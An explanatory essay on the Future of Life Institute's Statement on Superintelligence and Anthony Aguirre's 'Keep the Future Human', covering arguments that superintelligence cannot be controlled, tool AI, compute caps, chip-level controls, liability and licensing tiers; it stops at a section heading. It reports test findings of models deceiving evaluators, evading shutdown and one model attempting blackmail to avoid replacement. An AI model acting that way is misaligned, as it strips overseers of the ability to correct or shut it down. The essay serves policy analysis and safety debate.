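# The strategy behind the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence and Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

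## What FLI and Aguirre called for, and how their position developed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the thirty-word Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until the public accepts it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Seven months earlier, Anthony Aguirre had argued in his long essay *Keep the Future Human* that governments should stop the race towards such systems and favour AI tools that people can control. The essay explains the reasoning behind the position that the statement summarises for the public, and it proposes laws.

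FLI is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. It has about 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Aguirre, its head, is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. His FLI biography, *Anthony Aguirre*, lists cosmology and statistical mechanics among his fields and the forecasting website Metaculus among his projects. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is FLI's best-known public voice. When the statement came out, Aguirre was executive director and Tegmark was president. FLI's staff page, *Our people*, now lists Aguirre as President and CEO and Tegmark as Founder and Chair.

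Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. People usually mean AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but some use the term for what others call superintelligence, as O'Brien (2025) noted for the Associated Press in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Aguirre uses AGI more narrowly to mean autonomous general intelligence, a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the speed in FLOP per second. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of compute, on scarce and specialised chips. This matters to the debate because it means governments can measure and limit compute.

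### The text of the statement

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want it to stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The ban would therefore remain if the public opposed superintelligence, even if every expert considered it safe. FLI did not specify who would enforce the ban, in which countries, or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

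FLI explains the statement mostly in its preamble. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reproduced the whole text in the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In the preamble, FLI grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but objects that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists worries ranging from people losing their economic usefulness, to lost freedoms and threats to national security, to human extinction. FLI says it wants to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Mowshowitz accepts that purpose and treats the text as a declaration for people to rally around, with the policy still to be worked out.

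By the preamble's definition, superintelligence would "significantly outperform all humans" at essentially every cognitive task. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely, as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every living person at six cognitive tasks in ten, and was mediocre at the other four, would meet the release's definition but fall well short of the statement's. In the same release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a signatory, said frontier AI systems might soon surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks". That is a still lower bar, but he was not defining superintelligence. In a law, this wording would determine which projects were criminal. FLI should be held to the statement's stricter definition because that is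 the one people signed.

FLI launched the statement on 22 October 2025. O'Brien reported it that day, and FLI's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the same date. The press release on FLI's website is now dated 27 March 2026, and FLI's list of open letters puts the statement under 22 September 2025, but neither is the launch date.

### From a six-month pause to a ban with conditions

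FLI had made similar demands before. In March 2023 it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Our Position on AI* (2024), a page on its website dated 27 May 2024, sets out what the organisation officially supports.

| Document | What would stop | Minimum term | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months | No formal condition; labs were to write shared safety protocols in the meantime |
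| Position page, May 2024 | New frontier training runs | None | Adequate oversight, safety and regulatory mechanisms |
| Position page, May 2024 | Development of superhuman AGI or superintelligence | 15 years | Provable safety guarantees, and global deliberation and consent |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

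FLI addressed the letter to "all AI labs" in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its newest and strongest model at the time. FLI wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that FLI had not explained how verification would work. The demand was narrower than its reputation suggests. FLI wrote that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the experts who signed, describes the call as very precise and as leaving most companies and researchers unaffected. No major developer paused. O'Brien recalled that Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

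FLI's 2024 position went much further. It still wanted a pause on new frontier training runs, and added a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years. Even after that, development could begin only with "satisfactory and provable safety guarantees" and after a worldwide process of deliberation and consent. The 2025 statement loosened both conditions, replacing provable guarantees with scientific consensus and global consent with public buy-in. FLI also dropped the 15-year minimum and the pause on frontier training from the statement. On paper, the famous 2025 demand is milder than the little-noticed 2024 one. If both of its conditions were met by 2030, the statement would let work on superintelligence begin then, while the 2024 moratorium, counted from its publication, would hold until at least 2039.

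A ban with conditions stays in place until somebody shows that the conditions hold, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build. A ban with an end date expires unless somebody renews it, so a developer can wait out six months while improving its algorithms and buying more chips, then resume roughly where it would have been anyway. Under a conditional ban, the only way to shorten the wait is to produce evidence of safety and win people over.

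The main reason for preferring conditions is that nobody knows how long the safety research will take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says that a pause of perhaps five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but might still be too short. Researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so they cannot choose the right number of years in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short pause from a moratorium lasting as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", and expects that understanding AI systems well enough will probably take years or decades of focused effort. It still considers a short pause useful, because more people and political will could go into working out the moratorium during that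 time.

The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the conditions are met, and FLI attached no measure to either. It is unclear how many dissenting scientists would break a consensus, whether 55 per cent support in a poll would count as strong buy-in, or whose poll should be used. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. The commenter has a point about buy-in, because people mostly come to accept a technology by using it, and they can't use one that is banned.

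In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. He said he would have kept silent about a plain demand never to build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had taken the condition for a concession to people like Ball. To learn whether a system is safe, researchers may have to build something close to it, and if the ban covers that too, they cannot get the evidence they need. The 2025 wording eases the problem a little. Nobody may ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, as Mowshowitz concedes, but scientists can agree that a risk has become acceptably small, as they do for most technologies.

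Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who signed the statement, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. His description is defensible, despite the statement's use of the word "prohibition", because the prohibition could be lifted once its conditions were met. Governments treat new medicines similarly, barring companies from selling them until a regulator is satisfied, although medicines do not also need public support.

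### The essay before and after its new title

Aguirre's essay predates its current title. The preprint server SSRN lists Aguirre (2023), *Keep the Future Human*, as posted on 17 November 2023 and last revised on 6 March 2025. Between those dates, FLI's position page listed it as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. Aguirre uses "closing the Gates" to mean preventing the development of full AGI and superintelligence.

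In the 2023 text, Aguirre wrote of a single Gate, and his target was "superhuman general-purpose AI". His core argument was already that companies were competing to build systems far beyond human ability, that human institutions could not control such systems, and that humanity should therefore not build them. He also already proposed a worldwide cap on compute. He did not rule out superhuman AI forever. He argued that little would be lost by waiting, since almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, once developers could build it safely, preferably with proof that it was safe.

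In a later revision, which cites research from 2024, Aguirre placed the cap inside a licensing system. He added that new techniques might one day allow a controlled opening of the Gates, or that superhuman systems might never pass a proper analysis of risks and benefits. In the March 2025 version, he named AGI and superintelligence as the things to prevent and worked out liability rules and graded safety standards. He also wrote more about the AI he would like to see, and the subtitle ends with "What We Should Build Instead". Near the end, he left open the option of going further "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue". FLI asked for nearly the same two conditions that October.

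Aguirre wrote in the acknowledgements that the essay gives his own opinions and is not FLI's official position, though he called the two compatible. They are, but his proposal covers more systems. He wants to prevent full AGI, including systems at about the level of human experts, while the statement covers only AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially everything. A fully autonomous machine as good as a human expert at most things would therefore fall under his proposed ban but not the statement's. Signing the statement also did not mean endorsing his compute cap or his liability rules.

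### How much was new in 2025

FLI's opposition to superintelligence itself began before 2025. Aguirre was arguing against superhuman AI by November 2023, and FLI's official position included a moratorium on it by May 2024. Even the earlier pause letter, whose main text does not contain the word superintelligence, asks whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

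FLI probably did not rewrite the position page later and keep the old date. Copies of *Our Position on AI* from February and August 2026 have the same text, and both use the essay's early title, which an editor revising the page after March 2025 would probably have corrected. The job titles given for Aguirre and Tegmark are also out of date. Without a 2024 copy to compare, this is not proof, but it is good evidence that the call for a 15-year moratorium is as old as the page's date suggests.

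FLI never withdrew the stronger demand when it promoted the milder one. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned about AI systems that improve themselves and urged developers to consider slowing down. FLI responded with a press *Statement* (2026) that recalled its 2023 letter, and Aguirre welcomed the companies' recognition that a pause or slowdown "in certain developmental pathways" was crucial.

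The larger change in 2025 was in FLI's audience. It had addressed the pause letter to the laboratories, but now it sought support from a wider public. Before the 2025 launch Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of the major American developers, but he told O'Brien that he did not expect them to sign, because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom". He wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. He said earlier arguments about AI risk had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", and he thought the criticism had now become mainstream. The narrower demand suited the new audience because it let people who like and use AI sign without asking anyone to stop improving today's products. Mowshowitz observed that critics who think superintelligence is many years away should expect a reasonable version of the ban to have almost no effect on AI development until then.

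FLI had campaigned in public before, with films about autonomous weapons and advertisements ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In 2025 it campaigned around *Keep the Future Human*, giving the essay its own website and an executive summary for readers who did not have two to three hours for the full text. Aguirre discussed the essay on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, and FLI offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media conveying its ideas. When Tegmark announced the statement in a video that October, he presented it as the beginning of a broad movement and, as The National (2025) reported, used the essay's title to describe the movement's purpose: "We need to make sure we keep the future human."

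## Why Aguirre argues against racing to AGI, and what he would build instead

Aguirre opposes the race to AGI because he thinks whoever builds AI far beyond human ability will be unable to control it, and so will not gain its power. If he is right, nobody can win the race, and each government has a reason to stop that does not depend on goodwill towards its rivals. He must then show that the AI people could build instead would be worth having.

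### Three properties, with a test for each

In an appendix to the essay, Aguirre gives a test for each of the three properties that together make up AGI in his sense.

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or people can easily adapt it to do so | Self-driving cars, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
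| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks nobody trained it for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best; a general system must do so across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is expert at a single task. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. GPT-4 is general, but neither expert nor autonomous. DeepMind's game-learning program MuZero is both general and expert, and so was o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model when Aguirre published. He thought o3, with tools and supporting software, might already work at expert level in mathematics, programming and some sciences, though with limited autonomy.

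An AI agent of 2026 is a language model that also acts, such as by running code or using websites. It has GPT-4's breadth and at least o3's expertise, so its classification depends on its autonomy. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In February 2026, Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats* that METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, nearly two working days. He warned that the number was very noisy, but even a third of it would pass Aguirre's test.

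By the appendix's criteria, a leading 2026 agent is strong in all three properties and is no longer a tool by default. It is not full AGI either, because Aguirre reserves that term in the body of the essay for a system that does essentially all human cognitive work at top-expert level without help. He would still count the agent as a tool if its developer could guarantee human control. Having the user approve each important step is not enough, because the autonomy test covers whatever people can easily make a system do, and anyone who can switch off the approvals can make the agent act alone.

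### The argument against the race

Aguirre sees two main forces behind the race. Companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, in a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Governments fear that the first country to build it could gain a military advantage that nobody else could overcome. His argument against both has four premises:

1. People cannot keep control of systems that far exceed them in autonomy, generality and intelligence.
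2. Such systems therefore absorb power, and do not grant it to whoever builds them.
3. A race to build them can end in four ways, and only one is acceptable.
4. Tool AI can deliver most of the benefits that people want from AGI.

Aguirre concludes that each power has a selfish reason not to race to AGI. In his endorsement on the essay's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, Stuart Russell says that building AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it for the benefits, and that they can get the benefits without it. Russell leaves out the race, which Aguirre needs to explain why governments that understood the danger might still continue.

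The second premise does not require a machine rebellion. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive has to do the same, and the AI's advice keeps being good, until all the executive does is click "yes, go ahead". A military commander would face the same pressure. Governments that let this happen would lose control of their own countries.

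An agreement or an outside force could stop the race. One party could win by building strong AGI and then stopping everyone else. The racers could destroy one another's capacity to continue. Or several could reach superintelligence at roughly the same time.

Aguirre sees no good way for the race to end, which leaves stopping as the only option. The first party to reach AGI would also have to shut down its rivals' projects, because they would soon catch up. Rivals that saw this coming would expect to lose all their power, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Aguirre thinks they would try to seize or destroy the leading project, perhaps starting by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and that this could grow into a catastrophic war. If several parties reached AGI together, each would have neglected control in order to keep up, and the AI systems would end up in charge. If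 the parties somehow kept control, hostile states would each command enormous power, and he expects war in that case too.

The list is not complete, because progress could also stall before superintelligence, or rival states could hold powerful but limited AI for decades and deter one another, as nuclear powers have done. Aguirre answers that AI would not stay limited, because competition would push developers to keep advancing it and AGI could improve itself. But he also writes that the step from AGI to superintelligence "is not a law of nature", and that developers who felt no pressure to race might prevent it.

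Aguirre's model for stopping the race is the end of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union came to see that nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who met no retaliation, and then agreed to reduce their arsenals. Aguirre told the podcast *Clearer Thinking* (2025) that the United States and China would each have to reach a similar conclusion for "their own individual selfish reasons".

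A government would not need to be certain that control was impossible to have reason to hold back. Aguirre gives no numbers, but suppose a government puts its chance of controlling a superintelligence at p. Let V be the gain from controlling it and L the loss from failing, both measured against a world in which nobody builds one. If its rival holds back, the government should race only when pV is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p is greater than L/(V + L). If it thought losing control would be ten times as bad as dominance would be good, it should hold back unless it was more than about 91 per cent confident of staying in control.

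If a rival is racing anyway, holding back no longer prevents the disaster, and a government that sees some chance of controlling the technology may prefer to take that chance itself. Each country therefore has a strong selfish reason to abstain only if it expects the other to abstain too. Aguirre accepts much of this, and told *Clearer Thinking* that it would be a problem if only one of the two countries were convinced.

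### Can people control something far beyond them?

Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. Parents are aligned with their small children, since they try hard to keep them safe, but the children do not control their parents. An employee may disagree with the chief executive about everything and still follow orders. An aligned superintelligence might treat people well, but people would not be in charge.

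He developed the point in a later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025). He writes that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they could not do this with a superintelligence. First, control is adversarial, so people would be up against something faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and complex for people to control meaningfully. Third, competition pushes companies to hand over authority to AI systems before they have any robust means of controlling them.

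In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) at Aguirre's own institute write that a system which robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable. On that view, solving alignment would also solve control, at least for the developer. Aguirre disagrees, mainly because of his speed argument.

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of their company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive". He explained in *Import AI 435* (2025) that even well-meaning staff would find ways to work around a boss who was hardly ever available. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects similar speeds in *The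 Adolescence of Technology*, with AI working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world may slow it down.

Aguirre himself pointed out a gap in the speed argument on *Clearer Thinking*. A system that has to keep coming back for approval "runs at your speed", so people lose control through speed only after they let it act without approval. They could refuse, but they would give up most of the advantage of a fast machine, and a competitor might not refuse. The speed argument therefore depends heavily on autonomy and competition, and much less on intelligence.

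Aguirre compares a human controlling a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws might require everyone to do what the fern wants, but the fern and the company differ so much that the requirement would mean nothing. The comparison makes the human position look worse than it is, because a fern has no plans or language and did not design the company. People choose how to train an AI system and can test copies of it before they rely on it.

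#### What Ashby's law supports

Aguirre also appeals to mathematics, citing the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. In Aguirre's rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. If the law were that strict, people could hardly control anything complicated.

Ashby's law is weaker than that. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, explain that Ashby's regulator has to keep certain essential variables within acceptable bounds despite disturbances. In the simplest case, where any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, a regulator with R responses facing D disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain, but three responses may be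 enough if all four outcomes are acceptable. For example, a thermostat can control a room's temperature without tracking every air molecule.

People might therefore be able to control a superintelligence without following its thoughts, if they care only that it stays inside its data centre, harms nobody and stops when told. But unlike the weather acting on a thermostat, a hostile superintelligence would look for ways to defeat its controllers. Each new plan it found would be another disturbance to counter, and it could presumably find them faster than people could prepare responses. Ashby's law therefore supports Aguirre if the system is working against its controllers, but he cannot use it to show that even an aligned system would be uncontrollable.

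Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humanity could keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling AI. It could also lose control because systems far below superintelligence disrupted the things people rely on. This undercuts Aguirre's first premise but supports his second, since people can lose power even if no AI system gains it.

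Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but he says in a note that the formal results are less thorough than pure mathematics would demand. He cites the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) also correctly observes that nobody has proved that control is possible, but this does not show that it is impossible. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, address a narrower problem. They define a property, shutdown instructability, and prove that a system with this property will shut down when appropriate, leave humans their autonomy and avoid harming its user. The proof does not establish whether a particular trained model has the property.

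In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre also accepts that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by extending formally verified systems slowly and with extreme care, though this would mean reversing nearly all current priorities. His first premise is therefore best read as a claim about systems built with today's methods and under today's pressures. This narrower claim is enough for his argument, since a government deciding whether to race now has only today's methods.

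#### The evidence from tests

In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that AI systems were already deceiving evaluators and evading shutdown in tests. Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence from such tests by rating 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered all of the property being tested and applied outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence rather than estimating a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing goals or reproducing patterns in contrived settings. Evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against models having it. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so the review provides little evidence about the agents of late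 2026.

None of the 19 studies applied convincingly to real deployments, but this weak evidence does not show that the models are safe. For the most dangerous abilities, Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run a study that applies convincingly to real deployments. Aguirre relies more on the trend. In July 2025 he told *Clearer Thinking* about an Anthropic model that learned of a plan to replace it and eventually tried to blackmail the developer, which he thought earlier models had not been clever enough to attempt. He also found it hopeful that models' ethical views seem to become more coherent as the models become more capable. That could make them safer, but he did not expect it to make them easier to control.

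AI companies plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. Aguirre mocks the plan with another fern, which charms a first-grader into writing instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns. Aguirre assumes that the fern's wishes get lost on the way up, but the companies hope to prevent that loss.

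The argument is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. Aguirre grants that people might manage autonomous AI at the level of human experts, since they more or less manage a world full of clever people. He argues for banning it because he expects it would soon lead to something more powerful. A government that believed it could stop at expert level would still have a reason to race to that level.

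### Tool AI and its costs

Aguirre's proposals to governments leave room for AI tools, and the chapter *Engineering the future* describes several kinds. A passive system answers questions and leaves any action to people. A narrow system does a small range of tasks, perhaps far better than any person. A composite system joins AI models to ordinary software so that people can follow and check the work. For example, a protein model and a language model might send their outputs to a program that logs each step for a scientist to approve. The whole system could be highly capable even though none of its parts would be close to AGI.

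Tool AI must also stay under meaningful human control. Aguirre wants people to make the key decisions, with guaranteed limits on whatever the system does by itself. Each guarantee would consist of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a human can always shut the program down. He says engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger programs.

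Aguirre's best example of what tools can do is AlphaFold, which needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". These examples show that tools can be very useful, but not that they can deliver almost everything people want, and Aguirre never measures what would be missing. Some jobs that seem narrow need broad knowledge. He notes that self-driving cars have proved difficult for this reason, and told *Clearer Thinking* that a good poetry writer would probably be hard to build without general ability.

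A larger difficulty, which Aguirre concedes in a note to the essay, is that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others. It may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and under his test, a system that can easily be made autonomous already counts as strong in autonomy. So even if one of the most advanced general systems only responds to questions, it may not qualify as a tool. Aguirre suggests training models with limited ability to plan, or building systems that avoid answering questions about what to do. Narrow and composite tools look like the safer choice.

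Aguirre acknowledges that waiting to build AGI would delay cures for all diseases, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that a war or a collapse of society would make new cures useless, whereas the benefits of AGI can wait. Waiting is reasonable if the danger is as great as he believes, but people who died of those diseases in the meantime would not share in the benefits.

Tools would also bring risks. Aguirre expects them to displace many workers over several years, and says some form of basic income or assets will probably be necessary. He thought institutions could probably manage tools about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025, a level the agents of 2026 have passed. He proposes that governments worried about security run an Apollo programme for trustworthy AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Apollo programme would put public money into secure chips, verified software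 and scientific research.

In 2026 he took the idea further in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. He discussed it on FLI's podcast on 11 May, in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026). According to FLI's notes on the episode, he now describes four races, for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, and argues that they concentrate power and weaken people's ability to run their own lives. He wants developers to build tools for particular purposes, under human control, with liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

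The series grew out of a worry Aguirre had described to *Clearer Thinking* in July 2025. His greatest fear was less a rogue AI than AI used to pursue simple targets, such as attention and company revenue, faster than society could adapt. This argument applies whether or not people could control a superintelligence. It also covers products that his three properties miss. A companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking may have little autonomy and no great expertise, and would pass the 2025 test for a tool.

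## Limits on computing power, liability and licensing

Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence by limiting computing power, because a government can count chips, whereas experts could argue for years over whether a particular AI system is autonomous or general. He doubts that such a limit could stop AGI unless it was very low, so he also proposes liability law and licensing for systems close to AGI.

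### Why start with the hardware

Software spreads easily across borders, but the chips that powerful AI needs are very hard to make, and Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips. TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design the hardware. A government could enforce a limit on computing power with these companies' help, and most computer owners would notice little.

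Manufacturers can also build controls into chips, which nobody can do with uranium. Many phones already refuse to run unapproved operating systems and become useless to a thief. An AI chip could likewise hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages to a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold the chip. This would allow several kinds of control:

- The governor could check a chip's location by timing its signed reply to a query. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.
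- A metered licence would let a chip do a fixed amount of computation and then stop until the governor renewed its permission. Several governors could share the decision, so that no single company or country controlled it.
- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that was not on an approved list. Training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, so this would limit the size of the model.

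Aguirre writes that current chips already have the hardware for a first version, though a robust system would need new generations of chips.

### The caps and what counts towards them

"Keep the Future Human" proposes requiring developers to report the compute of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. They could start with good-faith quarterly estimates, and eventually each output would carry a cryptographically certified total. Governments would prohibit anything above 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. Aguirre offers both caps as starting values that governments could adjust.

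In early 2025, reaching the reporting speed took roughly 100 of Nvidia's newest B200 chips, worth about $5 million. The speed cap is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would have taken about 10,000 of those chips, worth about $500 million. The cap on total compute limits how capable a system can become, and the speed cap addresses Aguirre's worry about systems that run too fast for people to supervise.

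The total covers everything that contributed to an output, including the model's training and any earlier AI outputs it built on. A system running at the capped speed uses 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If its training had taken 9×10²⁶ FLOP, it would have only 10²⁶ left, enough for less than 12 days. Aguirre stops counting earlier inputs at the point where a person has significantly changed them, so an agent that people regularly redirected could keep working without reaching the cap.

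The same rule covers distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If a student takes 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train and its teacher took 8×10²⁶, the student's total is 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the cap even though neither training run did so alone. Without this rule, a developer could evade the cap by splitting a large computation among several models.

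The rule could also ban some models unintentionally. If each new model learns from the previous one's outputs, ten generations at 10²⁶ FLOP each add up to the whole cap, unless people have substantially reworked the data along the way. But Aguirre does not count discarded trial models, so a developer could train twenty candidates and report only the best.

Aguirre's speed limit is unclear for products with many users. He defines speed by the compute behind each successive output, but suggests approximating it with the speed of the whole cluster. A company serving millions of separate conversations from one very large cluster might exceed the limit under this approximation, even if no single conversation came near it.

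Aguirre told *Clearer Thinking* that the cap is "a pretty blunt instrument", most useful as a backstop. Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so the cap would ban a huge but harmless weather model and allow a smaller model that could help design a weapon. He would rather rely first on safety standards, then on liability. He still wants the cap because companies will be tempted to build superintelligence regardless of the standards, and because countries can agree on a number without arguing over definitions.

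### Liability and licences for AGI

Under ordinary fault-based liability, someone harmed by an AI system has to show that the developer was careless. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so that the developer pays even if it took every precaution. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so if an AI agent running on a cloud company's servers caused $1 billion of damage, the victims could recover the full sum from either the developer or the cloud company, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

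A developer could return to fault-based liability through a safe harbor by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was guaranteed to be safe and controllable. The developer would submit to an agency or an accredited auditor a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system's risk stays below a stated level. A second safe harbor would cover models below a compute threshold set at least ten times lower than the caps, and would require only a credible estimate of the model's compute.

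Aguirre hopes that companies facing such liability would not build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy. He puts liability first because it can start quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But no court can make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. He would therefore let judges halt dangerous projects in advance and have regulators take over through five tiers of licences.

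| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk, with required features such as a permanent kill switch |
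| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

A leading AI agent of late 2026 would belong in RT-3 by Aguirre's tests. His scheme bans only RT-4 systems outright, so a developer could lawfully build AGI by meeting the conditions for RT-3. He expects those conditions to stop AGI for now because he doubts anyone will be able to guarantee control of it soon.

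### What has changed since March 2025

When Aguirre published the essay, no trained model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was the one for xAI's Grok 4, which used about half that amount (5×10²⁶ FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles in a little over five months. A developer may therefore have since passed 10²⁷ FLOP without announcing it.

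The hardware to reach Aguirre's cap already exists. Lee (2025) put the capacity of the largest data centre at the time at more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expected that to more than double by the end of 2026. If GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, as outside estimates suggest, a data centre with twice that capacity could reach the cap in under six weeks.

More awkward for the proposal is a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adding that these included models that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN wrote that the figure also covers the later stages of training, and called it "really bad news" for agreements that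 depend on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Aguirre's cap would not have restricted most of these models, and their developer could have used ten times as much compute on the next one. The effect on liability is worse, because Aguirre's compute safe harbor can be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP. If lawmakers chose that figure, Anthropic could have escaped strict liability for some of the most capable agents in the world by submitting an estimate, provided the agents also ran below the speed threshold. Some of them might exceed the compute threshold if the total included the compute of earlier Claude models whose outputs were used in training. Lawmakers could also set the threshold much lower or drop this safe harbor. Even with the safe harbor, the licensing tiers would still apply, because RT-3 depends on what a system can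 do.

#### Better algorithms and a falling cap

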